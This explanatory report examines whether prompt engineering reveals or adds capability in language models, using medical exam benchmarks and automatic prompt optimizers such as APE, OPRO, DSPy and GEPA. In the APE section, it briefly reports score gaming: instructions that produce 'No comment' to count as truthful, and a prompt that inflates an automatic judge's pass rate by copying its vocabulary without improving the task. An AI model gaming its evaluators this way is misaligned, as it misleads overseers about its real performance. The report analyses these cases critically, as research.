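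The specialist model, Meditron, kept a lead over the prompted Llama 2 on all four benchmarks in the study, from 1.6 points on the medical parts of MMLU to 7.2 points on PubMedQA. This comparison is much better matched than the one between GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, though it is imperfect because Meditron's elaborate prompting used reasoning and a vote but no retrieved examples.

The paper's title nevertheless continues "prompt engineering can out-perform fine-tuning". The claim rests on a different model, Yi 34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, which reached 72.6% on MedQA with the same prompting. Yi 34B beat Meditron on three of the four benchmarks, but the two models have different bases, so the comparison has the same flaw as Microsoft's.

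### What medical training adds when each model gets its own prompt

Meditron's fine-tuning combined training on a lot of medical text with training on exam questions. Jeong and colleagues separated the two. They compared ten medical language models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion weights, with the general models they were built from. For the prompting tests, they left out any medical model already trained on the benchmark being used.

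They also chose a prompt separately for each model. They wrote 11 prompt formats and drew 10 sets of three solved examples, tried all 110 combinations on validation questions, and used the model's best combination on the test questions. In the zero-shot tests, they chose only among the formats. To account for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

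The table shows the share of all model-dataset pairs with each outcome. The clinical-note questions are about patients' records, such as whether a record shows that the patient has asthma.

| Questions | Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Base model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Zero-shot | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
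| Clinical notes | Zero-shot | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge | Both models fine-tuned on the benchmark | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Both models fine-tuned on the benchmark | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

With prompting alone, the extra medical training hurt more often than it helped, but much of the harm was to the form of the answers. When the researchers allowed only valid answer letters, the base model's share of wins on zero-shot knowledge questions fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and the medical model's share rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Some of the medical models had evidently become worse at answering in the requested form, which lowered their scores regardless of their medical knowledge.

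After both models in a pair were trained on the benchmark's training questions, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on knowledge questions. So medical text probably contributed only a little of Meditron's 19-point lead over Llama 2 with plain prompts, and training on exam questions and their format probably contributed most of the rest.

For medical knowledge, these results support the view that prompt engineering reveals what a model already had. Jeong's team suggests that general models may already have been trained on the same medical articles that developers later use to specialise them. If training on thousands more articles adds so little, a general model probably isn't missing much textbook medicine that a prompt could supply. However, the tests used short prompts without written reasoning or votes, and the largest models tested were weaker than GPT-4.

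Le and Wang (2025), in *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*, tested chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning on the same open models, using PubMedQA. Chain-of-thought prompts could help the untuned models, and fine-tuning on plain instructions raised accuracy significantly. Combining the two by fine-tuning on chain-of-thought prompts made some of the larger models worse.

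### A comparison that depends on punctuation

Jeong and colleagues also reran their tests as many earlier studies had, using the prompt that best suited the medical model for both models. This reversed the results for Clinical-Camel-70B, another medical model built on Llama 2. When each model had its own prompt, with three examples, Clinical-Camel never beat its base model on knowledge questions and lost on 36.4% of the datasets. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on 54.5% of the datasets and never lost.

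On one of the MMLU sets, the best prompts for Clinical-Camel and Llama 2 had identical instructions but different punctuation. Clinical-Camel did best with the word "Question" between pairs of asterisks and followed by an equals sign, while Llama 2 did best with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. The chosen examples could also differ, so punctuation may not be the only reason the models did best with different prompts.

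An equals sign adds no medical knowledge, so any part of the gain it produced is a very clear case of removing an obstacle. The gain also shows that a ranking of two models means little if only one has had its prompt adjusted. Across all the zero-shot knowledge tests, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when the researchers tuned the prompt for the medical model alone and counted every difference, however small, as a win.

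### Retrieved examples help weaker models more

Switching from random examples to the nearest ones was the step of Medprompt most likely to supply answers, and on MedQA it gave GPT-4 Turbo only 1.1 points. Maharjan and colleagues repeated the sequence of steps with Yi 34B, and the same switch did much more there:

| Points added by each step | GPT-4 Turbo, MedQA | Yi 34B, MedQA | Yi 34B, MedMCQA |
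|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning in the examples | 3.4 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Nearest examples instead of random ones | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Shuffled runs and a vote | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Total | 8.5 | 14.2 | 12.4 |

On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, choosing the nearest examples produced more than half of Yi's gain. One likely reason is that the MedMCQA training set has roughly 185,000 solved questions, compared with about 10,000 for MedQA, so a search is much more likely to find one that tests the same fact. The scores alone can't show how often that happened.

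An older study supports the same conclusion. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) tested InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, with and without Wikipedia passages in the prompt, taking a vote over six prompts each time. With the passages, the MedMCQA score rose from 42.4% to 48.8%, while the MedQA score fell from 50.0% to 49.3%. MedMCQA scores seem to depend more than MedQA scores on single facts, which a prompt can supply if the model lacks them.

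The size of the collection also seemed to matter outside medicine. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the five solved examples nearest to each question. Its average score over six benchmarks was 74.5% with no examples, 75.8% when the five came from a collection of 100, and 78.3% when they came from a collection of 300. These differences are small for 200 questions per benchmark, and the best method on each benchmark was never significantly better than the runner-up.

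The answer for GPT-4 Turbo may not hold for other models, because the same prompting method can draw mostly on what a strong model already knows but supply a weaker one with some of the facts it needs.

### Medical skill or exam technique

A model can also score well on a multiple-choice exam for reasons other than medical skill, and altering the questions is a way to check for this. Rewording a case should lower the score of a model that memorized the original sentences, but not of one that understands the case. If the correct option is replaced with "none of the above", a model that picks whichever option best matches the keywords will answer incorrectly. Deleting the finding that decides the case should lower the score to roughly chance. If the score stays high, the model must have been using some other clue.

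MedQA has one mild alteration of this kind built in, because it exists with four options per question and with five. In Microsoft's tests of March 2023, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with four options and 78.6% with five. Suppose that it knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed evenly on the others. With four options,

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.814, so k ≈ 0.752

With five options, the same k gives 0.752 + 0.248 / 5 ≈ 80.2%. The real score was 1.6 points lower, a difference of about 20 questions. GPT-4 may have reached a few of its answers by elimination, which an extra option makes harder, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

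The matched comparisons give stronger evidence that exam scores and clinical usefulness can diverge. After fine-tuning on each benchmark, the models trained on medical text beat their base models in 53.8% of comparisons on exam-style knowledge questions, but in only 6.7% of comparisons on real patients' clinical notes.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) tests whether models can both diagnose a disease and carry out the clinical assessment. The model has to ask the questions needed for a proper history and use tools to complete the necessary clinical actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result among 31 models. It gave the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of the 333 tasks but met every requirement in only 29.4%. Its main weakness was the required tool use, which it completed in 44.1% of cases, while it asked 89.9% of the required questions. On average, the 31 models gave the correct diagnosis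 in 73.6% of tasks and met every requirement in 13.4%.

A prompt that listed the expected tests would very likely raise the 29.4%. That gain would be hard to attribute to knowledge the model already had, since knowing which tests to order is a large part of what the benchmark measures. But a model may know which tests a doctor would order and not realise that it has to order them all to pass. Running the benchmark with a prompt telling the model to "complete every standard test", without naming any, would help to distinguish missing knowledge from a misunderstanding of the task.

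These retests concern how much a medical score is worth, and only indirectly where a prompt gain comes from. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's 80 or so extra correct answers on MedQA could depend on exam technique. To count them, researchers could run the plain prompt and Medprompt on the same altered questions and see how much of the gain remains.

### A prompt gain on an exam the model can't have seen

A new exam rules out the worry that Medprompt only helped GPT-4 remember questions from its training data. In their 2024 study of o1-preview, Nori and colleagues built a benchmark from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024. They removed questions with images or several correct answers and kept the remaining 275, each with five options, in Japanese.

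GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released the previous November, scored 87.3% with five examples and 92.7% with Medprompt. Both scores are well above the usual pass mark of about 80%. Medprompt added 5.4 points, or 15 questions, which is similar to the 6.3 points it added on MedQA from the same kind of baseline.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that Medprompt does more than help a model recall a public benchmark. But the exam is small, and a single net change of 15 answers gives only a rough estimate of the gain.

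### o1-preview without examples

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, reasons at length before answering, without being prompted to. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. On the Japanese exam, it scored 98.2% with a plain zero-shot prompt. On MedQA, it scored 96.0%, 5.8 points more than GPT-4 Turbo with the full Medprompt method.

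GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt still beat o1-preview on the clinical knowledge questions from MMLU (95.8% against 93.6%). On the official practice material for the third step of the US licensing exam, the first GPT-4 scored 81.3%, the newer GPT-4o 80.6% and o1-preview 80.7%. On the first step, by contrast, o1-preview had gained about nine points over GPT-4. The third-step questions may be flawed, since three such different models scored almost the same on them.

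Nori and colleagues then tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, repeating each test three times because the model's answers vary. Five solved examples lowered its MedQA score significantly. On the other benchmarks, examples mostly made no difference or lowered scores. A longer description of the task raised scores slightly. Majority voting with shuffled answer options raised the score on every benchmark.

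The loss from examples is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the added reading, in which solved questions teach the model something about the exam. The examples may well have taught GPT-4 something that o1-preview no longer needed. Nori's team thinks they might have confused o1-preview, and OpenAI warns in its guide that too much retrieved material can lower performance.

Some of the smaller effect of prompting is due to the lack of room for improvement. A score of 96.0% leaves about 51 wrong answers on MedQA, and Google researchers had found that a small but notable share of its questions have wrong labels, missing information or ambiguous wording. It helps to look at gains as a share of the errors that were left to remove:

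| Model on MedQA | Plain zero-shot prompt | Medprompt or a close copy | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 46.4 | 67.2 | 20.8 | 39% |
| Yi 34B | 58.4 | 72.6 | 14.2 | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.2 | 8.5 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | about 92 | about 8 | about half |

From Llama 2 to GPT-4o, the gain in points from prompting shrinks by more than half, but the share of errors that prompting removed doesn't shrink. The smaller gains therefore don't show that prompting had stopped working for these models. Examples in the prompt didn't reliably help o1-preview, however, even though it still got 16.1% of the MedMCQA questions wrong and so had plenty of room to improve.

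### Chain-of-thought prompts before and after reasoning models

Prompts that ask for written reasoning have had mixed results on medical questions. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, five instructions to reason step by step did worse on average than asking InstructGPT directly for the answer. MedQA was the only benchmark where any of them helped, and the gains were small (1.1 points in one case). A year later, adding reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 3.4 points. OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for o1-preview because the model already reasons by itself and such prompts can worsen its performance.

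The rise and fall makes sense if these prompts bring out a reasoning ability that a model already has. InstructGPT had little of this ability to bring out, and o1-preview uses it without such prompts. If the prompts had been supplying the reasoning, the weakest model should have benefited most. However, the three cases differ in more than the model. The 2022 study used bare instructions, and one such instruction, to think step by step, hadn't helped GPT-4 either. GPT-4 Turbo improved when the prompt included a set of worked examples.

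Prompts can still change how long o1-preview reasons. Nori and colleagues wrote one prompt that described an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer, and another that told the model to take all the time it needed. The second prompt led to much more reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of reasoning. Neither prompt contains medical information or advice on how to reason, so the difference must come from the extra computation.

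That computation costs money. Nori's team added up what OpenAI would charge for answering all 1,273 MedQA questions:

| Method | MedQA score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a few examples | 88% | $5 |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | 92% | $50 |
| o1-preview, five runs and a vote | 96% | $500 |

Each step adds about 51 correct answers, at a cost of roughly 90 cents per answer in the first step and almost $9 in the second. Medprompt made GPT-4o ten times as expensive to run without changing its weights, so at least part of what looks like better prompting is extra computing time. A developer could instead spend the same budget on a model that reasons for longer. One run of o1-preview cost less than Medprompt with GPT-4 Turbo and got more questions right.

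### Has training "internalized" the prompt?

Nori and colleagues write that advances in training "have begun to internalize the principles behind prompt engineering". If o1-preview now does without special prompting what GPT-4 had to be prompted to do with Medprompt, one might infer that GPT-4 already had the capability.

One part of Medprompt has moved into the model itself. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason before answering, which replaced the examples that had got GPT-4 Turbo to do so. Voting hasn't moved into the model, since it still raises o1-preview's scores and still requires running the model several times. The retrieved examples are no longer useful, but they haven't moved into the model in any obvious sense either.

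Even for the reasoning, the conclusion about GPT-4 doesn't follow, because the two models have different weights. A pupil who needed hints in March but passes without them in June, after three months of lessons, may have known the material in March or learned it since. The fact that OpenAI had to train the newer model doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked the ability either, because training can also teach a model to use by default something it could previously do only when asked. Evidence about GPT-4's abilities has to come from tests of GPT-4 itself, with its weights fixed.

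o1-preview also did far better than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, so its training must have involved more than building the prompt in. Recent results for open models suggest the same. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, tested 172 of them on 326,100 medical exam questions, nearly all in Chinese. Models with reasoning training scored 20 to 40 points higher than general-purpose ones. On the small set of US licensing questions, one of them, DeepSeek-R1-70B, scored 97%, compared with the 90.2% that GPT-4 Turbo reached on MedQA with Medprompt.

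A gap of 20 to 40 points is several times what reasoning prompts added for GPT-4 Turbo or Yi 34B. Not all of it can be credited to reasoning, because the models in the two groups also differ in size, age and training data. But if reasoning training only made permanent what a good prompt could already do, the gap should be much smaller.

### What MAI-DxO adds to the model inside it

Microsoft has since built a much more elaborate procedure around a model. In its system, MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them, check each other and weigh the likely value of each test against its price. The benchmark built for it, SDBench, turns published cases into something closer to an appointment. The model has to ask questions and order tests, and pays for them from an imaginary budget, instead of being given the full case history.

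*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) compares the system with the same model used alone. The model was OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1-preview. The costs are per-case estimates for the medical tests and exclude computing time.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, more thorough setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

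In the thorough setting, the panel adds 6.9 points at slightly lower cost. In the cheaper setting, it adds only 1.3 points, but the tests it orders cost less than a third as much. A benchmark that counted only correct diagnoses would show hardly any gain in the cheaper setting, although most hospitals would care a great deal about the savings.

MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. Since o3 gained less than average, at least one other model must have gained more. This is consistent with the medical exam results, where weaker models also gained more points from elaborate prompting.

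It is harder to say where the 6.9-point gain came from than it was for Medprompt's gain. None of Medprompt's steps was specific to medicine, but physicians helped design MAI-DxO, and telling a model to consider a test's cost before ordering it is the kind of advice a senior doctor gives a junior one. Some of the gain therefore plausibly came from medical know-how outside the model's weights, though o3 surely already knew that tests cost money and that first diagnoses can be wrong. MAI-DxO is also elaborate enough to be close to the point where Harding and Sharadin would find it reasonable to call it a new model.

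The panel accounts for only around 7 points of the system's lead of about 64 points over human doctors. The 2025 study reports that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, which implies that the physicians diagnosed roughly one case in five correctly. o3 scored 78.6% without the panel.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that the journal Science had published the study. In this version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, against 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without reference materials diagnosed 22% of them correctly. 박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors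 in the study were internists and general practitioners, while in a real hospital such cases would go to specialists or to a team.

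## How automatic prompt optimizers work and what they report

Prompt optimizers automate the kind of search that Microsoft researchers did by hand for Medprompt. On some tasks the gains are several times the size of Medprompt's, also without changing the model's weights. To judge whether such a gain reveals an ability or adds one, it helps to know what the optimizer could use, such as solved examples, scores, error messages or a stronger model.

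### The problem the optimizers share

Researchers measure an optimizer's effort in rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring of the result. Rollouts cost time and money, so the search has a budget of B rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues, who developed the optimizer GEPA, state the problem for prompts and weights together. With the weights W held fixed, it becomes

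π* = arg max over π of E[ μ(answer(x; π, W), a) ], using at most B rollouts

Here x is a question, a is its correct answer, μ is a scoring rule that gives a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all questions of the kind the system will face. The goal is to find the prompt π with which this model would score best on average, while running and scoring at most B examples during the search.

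No program can compute that average exactly, because it covers questions that nobody has written yet. The optimizer uses the average on its training examples instead, and researchers check the winning prompt on a held-out set. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. APE, OPRO, DSPy and GEPA therefore use a language model to produce promising candidates, and information from that model can end up in the prompt.

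### APE infers an instruction from examples

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced APE, the Automatic Prompt Engineer. It works in four steps:

1. The program shows a language model a few solved examples of a task and asks what instruction would lead from the inputs to the outputs.
2. It repeats this until it has a pool of candidates, 50 by default.
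3. It tries the candidates on a small part of the training examples and drops the weak ones, then tests the survivors on more.
4. It returns the instruction with the highest share of correct answers.

The outside inputs are a set of labelled examples and the scores. In the main tests, InstructGPT both wrote the instructions and answered the questions, so no stronger model was involved. The examples mainly help it identify the intended task. One task was to make nouns plural, and a model that can already form plurals can identify that task from a handful of pairs. All of InstructGPT's candidate instructions for this task worked reasonably well, whereas half of its candidates for a harder task were off topic.

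APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of the Instruction Induction benchmark. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's instructions scored 81.0% and the human ones 74.9%. APE also matched or beat the human prompt on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. These comparisons start from a competent human instruction, so they understate how much a good instruction helps. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, InstructGPT scored 10.4% with no request to reason and 40.7% with a well-known human phrase asking for step-by-step thinking. APE's version of the phrase raised this to 43.0%, so the automatic search added 2.3 points to a gain of about 30 that people had already found.

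An optimizer raises whatever the score measures, which may differ from the skill its users care about. Zhou's team also used APE to make answers more truthful, and some of the winning instructions got the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but is seldom useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case from a production system. A revised prompt raised the pass rate that an automatic judge gave to a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change. A gain like this doesn't fit the view that prompts reveal existing ability or the view that they add new ability, because the model didn't get better at the task.

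### OPRO shows the model its earlier scores

APE mostly generates its candidates in one round. Zhou and colleagues found that further rounds, in which the model rewrote the best instructions, helped only a little. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), relies on many rounds. At each step, the proposing model received the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, in ascending order of score, along with three solved training examples and a request to write a new instruction that would score higher. The program collected eight new instructions per step, scored them and updated the list, for up to 200 steps.

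On the GSM8K test questions, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% with OPRO's best instruction and 71.8% with the human-written step-by-step phrase. The headline gain of 8 points is the difference between these two scores. With no instruction the model scored 34.0%, so the same prompt gives a gain of 46 points over that baseline. The gains were smaller on another Google model, text-bison, which scored 68.5% with the best instruction, 64.4% with the step-by-step phrase and 56.8% with no instruction.

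Yang and colleagues also tested OPRO on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks. It beat the step-by-step phrase by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison, and by up to 50 points on individual tasks. Each task has at most 250 examples, and the search used a fifth of them, or about 50 questions. With 50 questions, a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the top scorer among hundreds of candidates probably owes part of its score to luck. Training scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores, so a gain on the training questions means little by itself. Most of the winning prompts still beat the human prompts overall.

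Feedback from scores greatly improved the search. When Yang's team asked for 50 GSM8K instructions at once, without feedback, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test. With feedback, the program had found an instruction that scored 76.3% by the fifth step, after about 40 attempts. The scores show the proposing model which wordings work on PaLM 2-L but contain no arithmetic, so they provide more information about the model than about the task. This fits well with the view that prompt engineering reveals capability the model already had.

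The optimizer didn't need a stronger model to propose instructions either. PaLM 2-L reached 79.9% with an instruction it had proposed itself, but only 74.5% with the best one from GPT-4. So at least on school mathematics, it's hard to argue that the prompt transferred skill from a better model. This conclusion may not hold for some BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the winning instructions contain task-specific advice.

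### DSPy collects examples from successful runs

APE and OPRO adjust one instruction for one model call. Many systems chain several calls, for example one that writes a search query and another that reads the results and answers. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, presented a programming framework for such systems. A developer specifies what each call takes in and returns, and DSPy then "compiles" the program, which means that it fills in the prompts:

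1. It runs the program on training questions and records the input and output of every call.
2. It checks the final answer. If the answer is right, it stores the recorded inputs and outputs as solved examples for the calls that produced them. If not, it throws the run away.
3. It puts together different sets of stored examples, tests each set on further questions and keeps the best.
4. If the developer wishes, the compiled program then serves as the teacher for another round, or several compiled versions run side by side and DSPy combines their answers.

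DSPy requires only final answers as labels. Medprompt similarly uses final answers to filter GPT-4's explanations. Developers using DSPy can also choose a larger model as the teacher, in which case the examples come from that model rather than the one being prompted.

On GSM8K, Khattab's team reported these scores for GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 13B on 300 development questions:

| Program | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
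|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| Direct answer | Own successful runs, two rounds | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| Chain of thought | None | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Chain of thought | Human-written reasoning | 78.6 | 34.3 |
| Chain of thought | Own successful runs | 80.3 | 43.3 |
| Chain of thought | Own successful runs, several versions combined | 88.3 | 43.7 |

Khattab and colleagues report larger headline gains on GSM8K, from 33% to 82% for GPT-3.5 and from 9% to 47% for Llama 2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles, scores rise from 32% to 46% and from 22% to 41%, respectively. However, these comparisons are between a bare program and a more elaborate one that writes out its reasoning, searches Wikipedia or combines several versions of the program. The 33% was also measured on development questions and the 82% on test questions. Compiling the chain-of-thought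 program without combining versions adds 30.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 16.6 for Llama 2, which is closer to a prompt gain in the strict sense.

Much of the rise from 24.0% to 64.7% seems to come from extra computation. The compiled prompts contained examples in which the model had worked through the problem inside the answer field, and these led it to do the same on new questions, even though that program officially has no reasoning step before the answer.

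In DSPy, Llama 2 scored 9 points higher with examples of its own reasoning than with human-written ones, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher. GPT-4 had likewise scored higher on medical questions with its own explanations than with clinicians'. In both cases the model itself had written the reasoning in the prompt, which supports the view that the prompt draws on capability the model already had. But the DSPy comparison favoured the models' own reasoning, because a search chose the best set of self-written examples while the human ones were selected at random.

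### MIPROv2 searches instructions and examples together

When a system makes several model calls, a single score for the final answer doesn't show which prompt was responsible. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* with an optimizer called MIPRO, now part of DSPy as MIPROv2. It first collects sets of examples from successful runs, as DSPy already did. A model then writes several instructions for each call, using summaries of the training data and the program, along with some successful runs.

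To choose among the combinations, the program scores a few on small batches of training questions and fits a statistical model that predicts how well the untried ones would do. It uses these predictions to pick what to try next and updates them with each new score. It also periodically tests the leading combinations on the full training set. The outside information consists of labels, scores and the proposing model's view of the data. In most of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions for a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and on the two hardest tasks GPT-4o produced the examples.

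The original tests separate the effect of instructions from that of examples. These are Llama 3 8B's scores on the test questions:

| Task | Unoptimized | Instructions only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with nested negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with special answer formats | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
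| HoVer (finding the pages to check a claim) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Iris (naming a flower from measurements) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelt prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease (yes or no) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

On the heart disease task, examples alone raised the score by 52 points, from 26.8%. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the low starting score suggests that many of the original answers were unusable, or that the model had the meaning of the labels backwards. About 23 points of the gain only bring the program up to the level of guessing. The remaining 29 could include real information about which patients in this dataset have the disease.

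The special answer formats for HotpotQA are clearer evidence that a prompt can add something the model lacked. The researchers invented rules under which the form of a correct answer depends on whether it is a person, a date or a place, and no model could have known them beforehand. They wrote these rules into the starting prompt, and the optimizer then gained 17 points by finding versions that Llama followed more often.

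Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that different sets of successful examples led to very different scores. They infer that good examples show the model how to reason successfully, as well as what format to use. This is plausible because examples that differed only in content should do equally well if only format mattered. But the finding doesn't show whether the model learned a way of reasoning from the examples or already had one that they elicited.

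### GEPA rewrites prompts after reading failed runs

MIPROv2 reduces each run to a score. Agrawal and colleagues' starting point for GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) was that a failed run contains much more than that: the model's reasoning, its search queries, and perhaps a compiler's error message. GEPA gives this text to a language model and asks for a better instruction. The search starts from a simple seed prompt for each call and repeats the following loop:

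1. It picks one of the candidate systems found so far, and one call within that system whose prompt it will revise.
2. It runs the system on three training examples and collects the full text of the runs, the scores and any written feedback from the grader.
3. A language model reads all this along with the current prompt, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. The new version tries the same three examples. If it doesn't do better, GEPA drops it.
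5. If it does, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

For the first step, GEPA notes which candidates have the top score on each validation example. It keeps every candidate that is best on at least one example, unless another candidate does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Suppose that prompt A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets only question 4 right, and prompt C gets questions 1 and 2 right. GEPA drops C because A gets the same questions right and one more. It keeps B, despite its low average, because A gets question 4 wrong. GEPA then picks between A and B in proportion to the number of questions on which each leads, so it picks A three times out of four.

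On four tasks with Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate prompt to revise gained 12.4 points, while always revising the candidate with the best average gained 6.1. The weights, training examples and feedback were the same. The size of a prompt gain therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the model, and a small gain from one search is weak evidence that a much larger one was unavailable.

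The budget has a similar effect. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA with a limit of 250 calls returned its five-word seed prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs, so the measured prompt gain in those runs was zero. With 1,000 calls, this happened in only 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

GEPA takes in more outside information than any of the earlier optimizers. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the grader's feedback lists the relevant documents that the system failed to find. On a test of following detailed instructions, it lists the requirements that the answer violated. GEPA also instructs the rewriting model to collect "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it into the new prompt, because the system may not have access to it later. This instruction closely matches the view that the gains come from information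 added through the prompt rather than from capability the model already had.

In one GEPA experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for a specialised AMD chip and was scored on how much of the chip's vector hardware the code used. With up to ten attempts per task and the compiler's error messages, it averaged 4.25%. During optimization, GEPA's feedback included sections of the technical manuals that matched the errors. With a single optimized prompt, the same procedure averaged 26.85%, with no access to the manuals at run time. GEPA optimized the prompt on the test tasks themselves, so this isn't a held-out result. Still, part of what the prompt supplied was clearly engineering knowledge from AMD's documentation.

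The model that rewrites the prompts can be another source of knowledge. In *RLPE* (2026), a study of training models to write prompts, GEPA used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol to revise the prompts. When the rewriting model is much stronger than the answering model, a gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge of the task.

### GEPA's results on two models

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. They compared it with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights. For each training question, GRPO has the model answer several times, here twelve, and scores the answers. It then changes the weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

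| Benchmark | What the system does | Seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Finds and combines facts from Wikipedia | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| IFBench | Obeys exact instructions about its output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| HoVer | Finds the pages needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | Gets outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 86.3 |
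| AIME-2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solves varied mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Average gain | | | +3.68 | +2.61 | +9.62 | +7.17 |

Merging is an optional step that takes the improved prompt for one call from one branch of the search and the improved prompt for another call from a second branch. On IFBench, merging left Qwen3 8B almost 9 points below its score with the seed prompt. Agrawal's team attributes this to settings that suited the other model better.

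MIPROv2 lowered the AIME-2025 score from 27.3% with the seed prompt to 20.0%. The test has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each one five times. Out of 150 attempts, it answered 41 correctly with the seed prompt, 30 with MIPROv2, 48 with GEPA and 57 with GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning. Differences of this size on 30 problems could easily be partly chance, including GRPO's lead over GEPA.

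OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini gained more. Its weights aren't public, so there is no GRPO column, but the table includes TextGrad, another optimizer that has a model criticise and revise prompts:

| Benchmark | Seed prompt | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
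| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Average gain | | +5.64 | +6.11 | +12.19 | +13.33 |

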